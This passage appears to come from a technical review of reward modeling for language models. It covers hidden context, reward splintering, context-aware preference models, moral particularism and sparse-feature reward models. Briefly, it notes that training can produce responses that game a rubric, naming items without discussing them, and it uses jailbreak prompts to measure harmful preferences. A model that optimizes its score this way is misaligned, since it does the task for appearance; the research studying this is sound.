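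Some datasets record who made each judgment. Movva and colleagues estimated a separate weight for each annotator in one of these, Community Alignment. Most annotators preferred lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Annotators differed about twice as much on this feature as on any other. Learning a person's own weight for it from 16 conversations improved the AUC for predicting their other choices by up to 1.1%. Eldagla and colleagues' personal terms made almost no difference on the same dataset, so the disagreement seems real, but modeling it adds little to prediction.

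Noise probably accounts for much more. In Revel and colleagues' analysis, GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness between the two responses in 73% of HH-RLHF pairs. The trained reward model scored the rejected response higher in 26% of pairs. Where GPT-4 Turbo did find a difference, it agreed with the human on 86% of the pairs that the reward model ranked correctly both before and after training on the dataset, but on only 34% of the pairs that the reward model ranked incorrectly both times. That pattern suggests careless or arbitrary labels, though it would also appear if raters used a criterion that both models missed.

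Noise and context are also hard to separate. Someone who wants a quick answer on Monday and an explanation on Tuesday will prefer different responses to the same question, and an analyst who doesn't know the person's purpose will call the difference noise.

### What a reward model learns when it can't see the context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a judgement but isn't an input to the reward model. It covers an annotator's identity, the criterion they were told to apply, facts about the user, and random error.

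The running example needs a small change to show this, because a reward model normally has access to the prompt. Suppose the prompt is just "Is 91 prime?" Some people who send it want a quick check and judge responses as they would under prompt A. The others are students who want to learn the method and judge responses as they would under prompt B. The reward model receives the same prompt from both groups.

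What the reward model learns depends on how training combines the two groups. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that ordinary Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, which is a response's average probability of beating another response from the set. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a reward model flexible enough to give any response any score. The table assumes that the two groups are equally large and that each person always chooses the response that is better for them. Its last column gives the average number of the other three responses that each response beats.

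| Response | Quick check | Student | Average reward | Responses beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Long and correct | 2 | 5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Short and wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Long and wrong | −1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If half of users are students and half are people in a hurry, the average reward favours length by half a point. The Borda count is tied, because it gives equal weight to a student who gains 2 points from a long answer and a person in a hurry who loses 1. If students make up 40% of users, the average reward still favours length by 0.2 points, but the short correct answer beats 2.6 other responses on average and the long one 2.4, so the reward model learns to score the short one higher. The average reward favours length once students exceed a third of users, but the Borda count does so only once they exceed half.

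When choices include random error, people who care more about the difference choose more consistently, which brings the two closer together. If people choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula and the data contain only the two correct answers, the long answer wins most comparisons once students exceed 38%.

The learned ranking also depends on which other responses are in the set. Suppose the set also includes the wrong lesson of length 2 from earlier, which scores −2 with people in a hurry and 4 with students. Students rank it between the two correct answers, and people in a hurry rank it last. With equal groups, the short correct answer now beats an average of 3 other responses and the long one beats 3.5, so the reward model prefers the long answer even though neither group's preference between the two has changed.

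Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the learned ranking matches the ranking by average reward if hidden context shifts every response's score by independent random amounts drawn from the same well-behaved distribution. That condition fails here because only the long answers' scores depend on who is asking. They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average reward using only data on which response each person preferred.

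Their remedy is to have the reward model predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. Ideally, the short correct answer would get a score of 3 with no spread, and the long one an average of 3.5 with a standard deviation of 1.5. A wide spread indicates that a response's quality depends on some hidden context. A cautious developer can train on a low estimate, such as the score that a response exceeds 99% of the time. Assuming a bell curve, that estimate is about 0 for the long answer and 3 for the short one, so the short answer ranks higher.

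The researchers tested this on HH-RLHF, where the hidden context is whether the rater was judging helpfulness or harmlessness. Predicted scores explained 89% of the variation when the model trained on helpfulness pairs alone, 77% on harmlessness pairs alone, and only 53% on both together. They then measured how often each model preferred a harmful response to a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a language model into misbehaving.

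| Training | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness pairs only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness pairs only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, range of scores, average used | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, range of scores, low estimate used | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement comes from using the low estimate, and the range alone doesn't help. This caution makes sense for safety, but in the running example students wouldn't get the long answers they prefer.

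### Inferring the context, then judging

A more direct approach is to work out which context matters. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) start from the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between basic value judgements, which are meant to apply in all conceivable circumstances, and non-basic ones, which are not. They think that many, perhaps most, comparisons ask for non-basic judgements, and mention that two annotators typically agree on only about 65% of pairs.

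They split the judgement into two steps. A model first infers the context z from the prompt x, then scores the responses given that context. If Δ is the reward gap between two responses,

Δ(x) = sum over contexts z of p(z | x) × Δ(x, z)

With 40% students, the average reward gap between the long and short correct answers is 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2. A developer who knows the gap for each context could combine the gaps by a rule other than averaging.

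The split also divides the error. When there is one true context c and the model infers ĉ, Pitis and colleagues show that

|Δ(c) − Δ̂(ĉ)| ≤ |Δ(c) − Δ̂(c)| + |Δ̂(c) − Δ̂(ĉ)|

where Δ̂ is the model's estimate of the gap. The first term on the right is the error of judging in the right context, and the other is the cost of inferring the wrong one. Suppose the user wants a quick check, so the true gap is −1, and the model estimates −0.8 for that context and +2 for a student. If it takes the user for a student, the total error is 3, of which 0.2 comes from judging and 2.8 from the wrong context. A model that judges well in any context therefore has only the inference left to improve.

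A more detailed context makes responses easier to judge, but the context itself is harder to infer. At the extreme, the context could be "the preferred response is the long one". Judging would then be trivial, and all the difficulty would be in inferring the context. Similarly, redescribing a reversed feature as one that always counts moves the difficulty into the feature's definition.

To test the judging step, they built a dataset of reversals. GPT-4 Turbo wrote prompts, each with two responses and two contexts, so that a different response is preferred in each context. One prompt is for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. If the context is that the user wants verified facts on nutrition and history, the essay about vitamins and the dish's Canadian origin is preferred. If the user wants to know the effect on the food industry, the essay about sales is preferred. Each context comes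 in two forms, a one-sentence criterion and a longer scenario about the user, such as a student preparing for a business competition. The dataset has 10,167 pairs for training and 1,000 for testing. In a check of 100 samples of each form, people agreed with the intended answers on 97% of the criteria and 95% of the scenarios.

| Model | No context | Criterion given | Scenario given |
|---|---|---|---|
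| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 90% | 75% |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 70 billion parameters | 52% | 93% | 81% |
| Mistral reward model, 7 billion parameters | 51% | 87% | 75% |
| The same model after training on reversals | 51% | 99% | 96% |

Accuracy without context is about 50% by design, since every response wins once and loses once. The other columns show that models can follow a stated context and that training on reversals helps a lot. They don't measure how often preferences reverse in ordinary use, because the researchers built a reversal into every item. On another synthetic benchmark, whose prompts already made the better response fairly clear, adding context raised the Mistral reward model's accuracy only from 89% to 92%.

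Models also ignore contexts that conflict with their usual preferences. Pitis and colleagues added an instruction to Chatbot Arena prompts that bad responses should receive high ratings. A reward model that followed this instruction would agree with the users' original choices much less than half the time. A 13-billion-parameter reward model agreed with them 72% of the time, the model trained on reversals 52%, and GPT-4 Turbo 39%.

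Inferring the context seems to be the harder step on real data. When GPT-4 guessed a context from a Chatbot Arena prompt and its two responses, the accuracy of the model trained on reversals rose only from 77% to 78%. When GPT-4 also saw which response the user had chosen, accuracy rose to 91%, but a context inferred this way can leak the answer. A fairer test used five invented user profiles, with GPT-4 Turbo choosing as each user would. The same model matched 53% of these choices without a profile, 80% with the true profile, and 76% with a profile that GPT-4 Turbo inferred from 32 of the user's earlier choices. Past choices can therefore supply much of the context missing from a single prompt, at least for simulated users with consistent tastes.

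Later results also show that reward models still have difficulty using context. The Skywork reward model averaged 70% on RMGAP, well below the 96% that the model trained on reversals reached with scenarios, although the two tests differ in difficulty.

### Features that come apart

A feature can also keep the same sign in every comparison anyone has collected and still mislead a reward model later. Suppose that in every training pair for prompt B, the long answer contains a worked explanation and the short one doesn't. Raters prefer the long answer by 2 points. The data fix only the sum of the weights on length and explanation, so all three of these rewards fit perfectly:

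| Weight of length | Weight of explanation | Gap between a long answer with no explanation and a short one | Raters choose the long one |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0 | +2 | 88% |
| 0 | +2 | 0 | 50% |
| −1 | +3 | −1 | 27% |

Once a language model learns to write long answers that explain nothing, the three rewards differ in whether they score longer answers higher. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, calls this problem reward splintering. Features that occur together in training stop occurring together in a new situation, and the reward learned from them becomes ambiguous.

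Splintering can look like a reversal. In the last row, people disliked padding all along, but an analyst who tracked only length would see its weight go from +2 in the old data to −1 in the new data, and might conclude that the new context had changed people's preferences.

Movva and colleagues found a likely candidate for splintering in real data. On Community Alignment, responses that emphasised sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. Hostility to the environment is an unlikely explanation, because about 75% of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. When the researchers read the examples, they found that sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts, so the responses that emphasised it were off topic. But sustainability is relevant when a user asks how to cut a building's emissions, and a reward model that had learned a negative weight on it would mark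 down the right answer.

Training makes features that usually occur together more likely to separate, because it reinforces whatever raises the score, including combinations of features that no rater has seen. In the medical experiment with rubrics, for example, responses named items without discussing them.

So a feature's constant sign in the data is evidence that the sign will stay the same elsewhere only if the feature varied separately from the features that usually accompany it. In the example, one new kind of comparison would be enough to choose among the three rewards, because they predict that raters will pick the long, unexplained answer 88%, 50% or 27% of the time. But to collect that comparison, someone first has to suspect that length and explanation can occur separately.

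## Putting the context into the feature

Distinguishing explanation from padding removes one apparent reversal, and redefining other features in a similar way might remove the rest. Length raises the reward for a response to prompt B and lowers it for a response to prompt A, but "length suited to the question" raises it for both. If every feature that reverses can be replaced in this way, no reward contains a true reversal and every reward can be split.

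### The argument and what it leaves out

The argument runs as follows:

1. Whenever a feature counts for a response in one context and against it in another, some more specific feature accounts for the difference and counts the same way in both.
2. We can write any reward in terms of these more specific features.
3. So every reward splits, and the part that depends on the context is empty.

The claim that a more specific feature exists is hard to dispute. Raters who prefer a short answer to prompt A and a long one to prompt B are responding to some difference between the prompts, unless their choices are arbitrary. Adding that difference to the feature's description removes the reversal in preference.

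We can also always rewrite the reward. In the running example, let "suit" be the length of the response multiplied by the sign of w, so that a long answer has a suit of −1 under A and +1 under B. Then

r = 3 × correctness + |w| × suit

gives the same scores as before, and suit never counts against a response. If a weight also depends on the rest of the response, we can take the reward itself as the only feature and give it a weight of 1.

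That last step shows what is wrong. Like the split that used a fixed charge K, this one exists whatever people prefer. The argument becomes interesting only if a grader can recognise the new features without knowing which response people prefer, if there are few enough of them to learn, and if they keep their signs on prompts that nobody has collected. Here is how three candidates for the running example do:

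| New feature | Can a grader recognise it without the verdict? | How many do we need? | What does it predict for a new prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length suited to the prompt | No | One | Nothing, until someone judges what length suits |
| Length in a reply to this exact prompt | Yes | One per prompt | Nothing |
| Length in a reply to a yes-or-no question | Yes | One per kind of prompt | A sign, which may be wrong |

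Only the last candidate could turn out to be false. "Is this lump dangerous?" is a yes-or-no question, but a patient who asks it probably wants more than one word. We could exclude questions about the user's health, but we would then have to deal with other exceptions. We could instead restrict the feature to users who want only the answer, but then its definition would again include the judgment that a short answer is better.

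The number of features depends on how the exceptions combine. Suppose 20 circumstances can affect the weight of length. If each one shifts the weight by a fixed amount, 21 numbers describe the weight in every case. If they can combine in any way, there are 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million, and each needs its own comparisons. If the weight is −1, the majority choice of five raters gives the right sign only 88% of the time.

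### The same dispute in ethics

Moral philosophers have had this argument about acts instead of responses. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), W. D. Ross listed what he called prima facie duties, considerations that he thought always count: keeping promises, making up for past wrongs, gratitude, justice, helping others, improving oneself and not doing harm. A promise to meet a friend always counts in favour of going, even when helping the victims of an accident outweighs it. Ross gave no general ranking of the duties, so his theory needs features that always count, but their weights don't have to be fixed.

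Shelly Kagan's article "The Additive Fallacy" (1988) criticises a common way of testing whether a factor matters morally, which is to compare two cases that differ only in that factor. In a pair of cases by James Rachels, one man drowns his young cousin for an inheritance, and another finds his cousin drowning and lets it happen for the same reason. The two men seem equally bad, so Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die doesn't matter in itself. Kagan replied that this follows only if a factor that matters in one case matters in every case, as it would if an act's moral status were a sum of separate contributions. Factors might multiply instead, or one might remove another's effect. In self-defence, killing an attacker may be no worse than letting him die, even if the difference matters elsewhere.

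Researchers make the assumption Kagan criticises when they change one feature of a response, record the change in reward, and apply the result to other prompts. His objection is stronger against additive splits than against monotone ones, which let the size of a feature's effect vary with context.

Jonathan Dancy denies that reasons keep even their direction. In *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), he defends holism about reasons, the view that a consideration in favour of something in one case may be irrelevant in another, or count against it. Having borrowed a book is normally a reason to return it to the lender. But if the lender stole it from a library, Dancy thinks the borrower has no reason to return it to the lender, not merely an outweighed one. His example of a full reversal is about belief. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. For someone who knows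 they have taken a drug that makes blue things look red, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue.

Dancy distinguishes a reason from the conditions that affect it. Some conditions strengthen or weaken a reason, which corresponds to a change in salience, and others disable it, which corresponds to a weight of zero. He accepts default reasons, which count unless something disables them. He also allows that a few reasons may never change, such as the fact that an act causes gratuitous pain to an unwilling victim, but the words "gratuitous" and "unwilling" rule out surgery and boxing.

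Generalists, who think that morality rests on principles, have replied with the argument for a universal split. Roger Crisp (2000) holds that reasons seem to vary only when we stop short of the ultimate reason. On this view, the borrower's ultimate reason is to return things to their rightful owners, and that never changes. Dancy would answer that the lender's ownership only allows the borrowing to count as a reason to return the book, and isn't part of that reason. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, in *Principled Ethics* (2006), argue that generalists can accept holism, because a principle can state when a reason counts. For example, a principle could be that pleasure counts in favour of an act unless it is pleasure in someone else's suffering.

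A reward model's scores are the same whether we put the context into the feature, as Crisp does, or leave it outside, as Dancy does. The part of the dispute that matters here is whether the list of exceptions ends. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith (2000) argue that there must be a pattern, because people learn moral words from finitely many examples and then apply them to new cases. A particularist can agree that people have this skill and deny that any list of conditions captures it. Both could be right, since a neural network can learn from examples a pattern that nobody can write down as a short list.

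### Asking people for the reshaped feature

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues try to build the more specific feature, which they call a calibrated feature, by asking people about it. Their method relies on their claim that context changes a feature's salience but not a person's preferences. For example, someone who puts safety before efficiency does so whether the stove is on or off, and both that person and someone with the opposite priorities would treat distance from a cold stove as irrelevant. A robot can therefore learn how context affects a feature separately from how much a particular person cares about it.

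The method starts with features that people can name, such as distance from the stove, each scaled to between 0 and 1. For each feature φᵢ, a small neural network takes its value and the full state s of the scene, including the stove's heat, and returns a reshaped value φ′ᵢ between 0 and 1. The reward is a weighted sum of the reshaped values:

r(s) = θ₁ × φ′₁(s) + … + θₙ × φ′ₙ(s)

The weights θ are specific to the person and don't depend on the context. If the stove is off, the network should give every distance the same reshaped value.

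The running example fits this form too. Let reshaped length be 1 for a short reply to A, 0.5 for a long reply to A, 0 for a short reply to B and 1 for a long reply to B. With θ = 2, being long lowers a reply's score by 1 point under A and raises it by 2 under B.

The researchers train the networks with contextual feature queries. A person sees two states and picks the one where the robot better respects a single named feature, or says they are equal. For distance from the laptop, people should pick a robot holding an empty mug near the laptop over one holding a full mug there. For distance from the stove, any two states with the stove off are equal. The network learns from these answers through the Bradley-Terry formula, and the robot then learns the weights θ from ordinary questions about which state the person prefers.

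These queries partly solve the problem of recognising the new feature. A person can answer them without deciding how much the laptop matters compared with the stove, so the answers don't reveal the person's overall preference. But asking which response better respects length, given its prompt, amounts to asking which length is better, so someone still has to make that part of the overall judgment.

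The answers can be reused for anyone who weighs the features differently. The queries can also compare states in different contexts. For instance, raters could say whether a one-page reply to prompt A is a worse choice of length than a one-line reply to prompt B. Comparing two responses to the same prompt can't provide that information.

### What the robot experiments tested

The researchers simulated a robot arm carrying a block, a cup or a utensil, with three features in each scene. They trained each reshaped feature on 100 contextual queries, then measured how well the method learned new rewards from a few preference questions. The baselines were networks trained on up to 50 other rewards at once, with the same total number of training queries.

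| Scene | Features that the context affects | Calibrated features, 5 questions | Best baseline, 5 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | Distance from the stove | 80.2% | 65.3% |
| Block | All three | 80.8% | 74.2% |
| Cup | All three | 80.7% | 71.4% |
| Utensil | All three | 79.3% | 75.4% |

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues report that their method reaches the same accuracy with a tenth as many preference questions, and that it does up to 15 percentage points better with 5 to 10 questions. The first row of the table shows the largest gap at 5 questions. The method had an advantage in that setting, because the researchers specified which feature the context affected and used all the queries on it. When the context affected all three features, the gain was between 4 and 10 points.

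These tests can't show that context leaves preferences unchanged, because the researchers built that assumption into the simulated users. Each user's reward was a weighted sum of reshaped features that the researchers had defined by formula. In all seven formulas, the context changes how much a feature matters but never which direction is better. A simulated user could have a negative weight and like being near a hot stove, but no user liked it in one context and disliked it in another. The experiments show that the method learns quickly when context doesn't reverse preferences.

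Twelve people also taught the robot their own preferences about two features, then rated the resulting models on a scale from 4 to 28. The average rating was 12.3 for the unreshaped features, 19.4 for those trained on 25 queries, 22.3 for 50 queries and 22.7 for 100 queries. So real people can answer these queries consistently enough to produce a feature that they recognise as matching their preferences.

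Their written descriptions bear more directly on the claim. Six of the 12 described the same general pattern of keeping sharper utensils further from a person, and seven described keeping further from the stove when it was hotter. The rest had their own variants, such as a fixed zone around the stove whatever the robot was holding.

Nobody described a clear reversal, which fits the claim, but this was an easy test of it. Both features concern distance from a hazard, and the instructions asked people how they wanted the stove's heat to affect the distance, which presupposes that it should. Even so, one participant wanted the robot's hand further from a hotter stove except when it held a spatula. The participant didn't say why, but a cooking robot has to reach the pan, so being closer may be better for that job.

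The method could learn such a reversal, because the network that reshapes a feature can give high values to large distances in one context and to small ones in another, as in the version of the running example above. The formula is therefore compatible with Dancy's holism, and the claim that only salience changes comes from the researchers' examples.

### Switching features off

In *Contextual Reliability*, Ghosal, Setlur and colleagues (2023) ask people the simpler question of whether a feature matters at all in a given case. Their main example is a self-driving car, and the feature is the speed of the car in the next lane. If the other car runs a red light, ours shouldn't follow. If it brakes at a pedestrian crossing, it may have seen someone we can't see, and ours should brake too. A rule that always uses the other car's speed fails at the red light, and one that always ignores it fails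 at the crossing.

In their method, people mark which features matter in a small share of the training examples, and a model learns to predict these marks for the rest. A second model then learns the task itself, with the features that don't matter deleted or replaced by noise.

The researchers tested their method on photographs of birds, where the background usually helps to identify the bird but sometimes misleads. In 5% of the images, they blurred and cropped the bird to make the background useful. Ordinary training reached 67% accuracy on the hardest group of images. Their method reached 73% with only 10% of the training images marked, matching methods that were given the context of every image. On driving data from Waymo, it reduced the error in predicting a car's path from 0.817 to 0.774.

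The driving data are good evidence that people can recognise what is relevant without knowing the final answer. Drivers marked which other vehicles mattered, although nobody had a list of driving contexts to give them. A small model trained on a fifth of the marked examples predicted the marks with 84.9% accuracy.

Ghosal and colleagues also show why it helps to share features that count everywhere. A separate model for a rare context can learn only from that context's examples. If the context makes up 1% of the data, their bound on that model's error is about 10 times larger than the bound for their method.

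But the method can only switch features off. In the researchers' theoretical example, one feature predicts the right answer in the common context and the wrong answer in the rare one. A model trained in the ordinary way relies on this feature and does worse than guessing in the rare context. Their method ignores the feature there, which is sensible when the reversed correlation is an accident that may not last. When a preference really reverses, ignoring the feature loses information, just as a gate with non-negative weights does with a plain length score.

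### Sparse features with fixed signs

Both methods rely on people to name the original features. The sparse autoencoder reward model (SARM) of Zhang and colleagues takes them from inside a language model instead. The researchers train a sparse autoencoder on a billion tokens of general text, using the activations at the end of each sentence in the model's middle layer. For their largest model, which starts from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the dictionary has 65,536 features, of which 192 are active at a time. They then discard all the layers above the middle one, attach the autoencoder's encoder there, and train a final layer on about 80,000 preference pairs. The reward is

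r(x, y) = w₁ × z₁ + … + wₙ × zₙ

where zᵢ is how strongly feature i fires and wᵢ is a constant. The sign of wᵢ therefore fixes whether the feature raises or lowers the score, and the prompt can only affect whether the feature fires and how strongly.

SARM builds the conclusion of the argument for a universal split into a network. Each feature's weight is the same in every context, and its sign determines whether the feature counts for or against a response. But an ordinary reward model also ends in a weighted sum, so SARM is an improvement only if people can tell what SARM's features represent.

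GPT-4o wrote the labels below after reading passages on which each feature fired. The weights are in units of one ten-thousandth:

| Label | Weight | Passages on which the feature fired |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations and programming | +8.0 | A chemistry calculation, advice on reusable code |
| Ethical considerations | +7.1 | Advice on sensitive information, an offer to answer more questions |
| Derogatory and offensive | −8.3 | An insulting joke set in a bar, tips on using aliases |
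| Harmful actions and advice | −8.8 | Advice to delete evidence of hacking |

Some of these labels describe things that count differently depending on the prompt. Calculations don't improve a letter of condolence, and a comedian might ask for an insulting joke. The features may fire only where they suit the prompt, but we can't tell from the labels. Zhang and colleagues also illustrate a feature labelled "profanity", which fires on a description of a foul-mouthed robot and on a sentence about deciding to stop swearing. Whatever its weight, it moves the reward in the same direction for both.

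Better evidence that a feature fires selectively comes from a test in which they multiplied the weight of one safety feature. This raised the rewards of good responses to safety prompts and barely changed the rewards of all other responses. The test covers only one feature, which they had picked because it fired more on the better responses to safety questions.

The fixed signs reduce accuracy little or not at all. The largest SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for a Skywork reward model, 72.3 for GPT-4.1 and 66.5 for ArmoRM. Replacing the trained encoder with a random one of the same size lowered the score to 68.4, so the features learned from general text help.

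SARM reaches this accuracy with a frozen encoder, but preference training still changes the layers below it, which determine the encoder's input. If people prefer long answers to B and short answers to A, these layers can learn to activate one feature for long answers to B and another for long answers to A. The final weights then look constant because the dependence on context has moved into layers that nobody has interpreted.

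### How many features, and whether they last

The sparse approach also suggests that preferences are spread over many features. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SparseRM*, keep far fewer features than SARM. They count how often each feature is active in preferred and in rejected responses, and select the 128 that lean most towards the preferred ones and the 128 that lean most the other way. They measure how far the language model's internal state points in each of these 256 directions, and a small neural network turns the measurements into a score. Accuracy on three datasets of about 1,000 to 2,500 pairs was high, but it depended little on the choice of directions:

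| Input to the scoring network | Safety | Adversarial prompts | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Full internal state | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |

Random directions do almost as well because the information about preferences isn't confined to the selected features. The labels "positive" and "negative" are also less informative than in SARM, because they describe average leanings on one dataset. The scoring network isn't a weighted sum, so a feature can raise the score of one response and lower the score of another. For example, one of the strongest features on the truthfulness data responds to negation or disagreement, which makes an answer better when it corrects a myth but worse when it denies a fact.

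*Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) ranked features by how differently they fired on two classes of examples and also found a diffuse pattern, with differences of only about 0.1 spread across many features. It examined two strong features closely. One responded clearly to symbolic mathematics. The other responded to words such as "think" and "must", but also to common function words, so its meaning was uncertain.

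Sparse features may still carry over to new cases a little better than dense ones. Liu and colleagues used their reward model to filter a language model's own responses, which differ from the pairs the reward model had learned from, and trained the language model on the responses that remained. The resulting model scored 79.9% on safety, compared with 78.7% when the reward model had used the full internal state. The gains on the other two datasets were 0.9 and 0.3 points. The researchers think the selected directions are more stable when the text changes, but the differences are small.

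Some features a reward model learns shouldn't have a constant effect. *SteerRM* (2026) writes pairs of responses that differ only in format or style, finds the sparse features that respond to the difference, and suppresses them when the reward model scores a response. This removes a bias without retraining, but it also suppresses the features on prompts where format matters, such as a request for a table, unless other features detect that the response is doing what the user asked.

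Detecting whether a response follows the instruction is the hardest part. One category of RewardBench 2 tests exact instructions, such as a request to avoid a certain letter. SARM scored 42.5 there, ArmoRM scored 41.9, and the best model in Zhang and colleagues' comparison scored 46.9. Guessing would score about 25. "Follows the instruction" keeps its sign on every such prompt, so it is the kind of feature that should exist if the argument for a universal split is right. But a model with fixed weights still has to work out what following each new instruction would look like.
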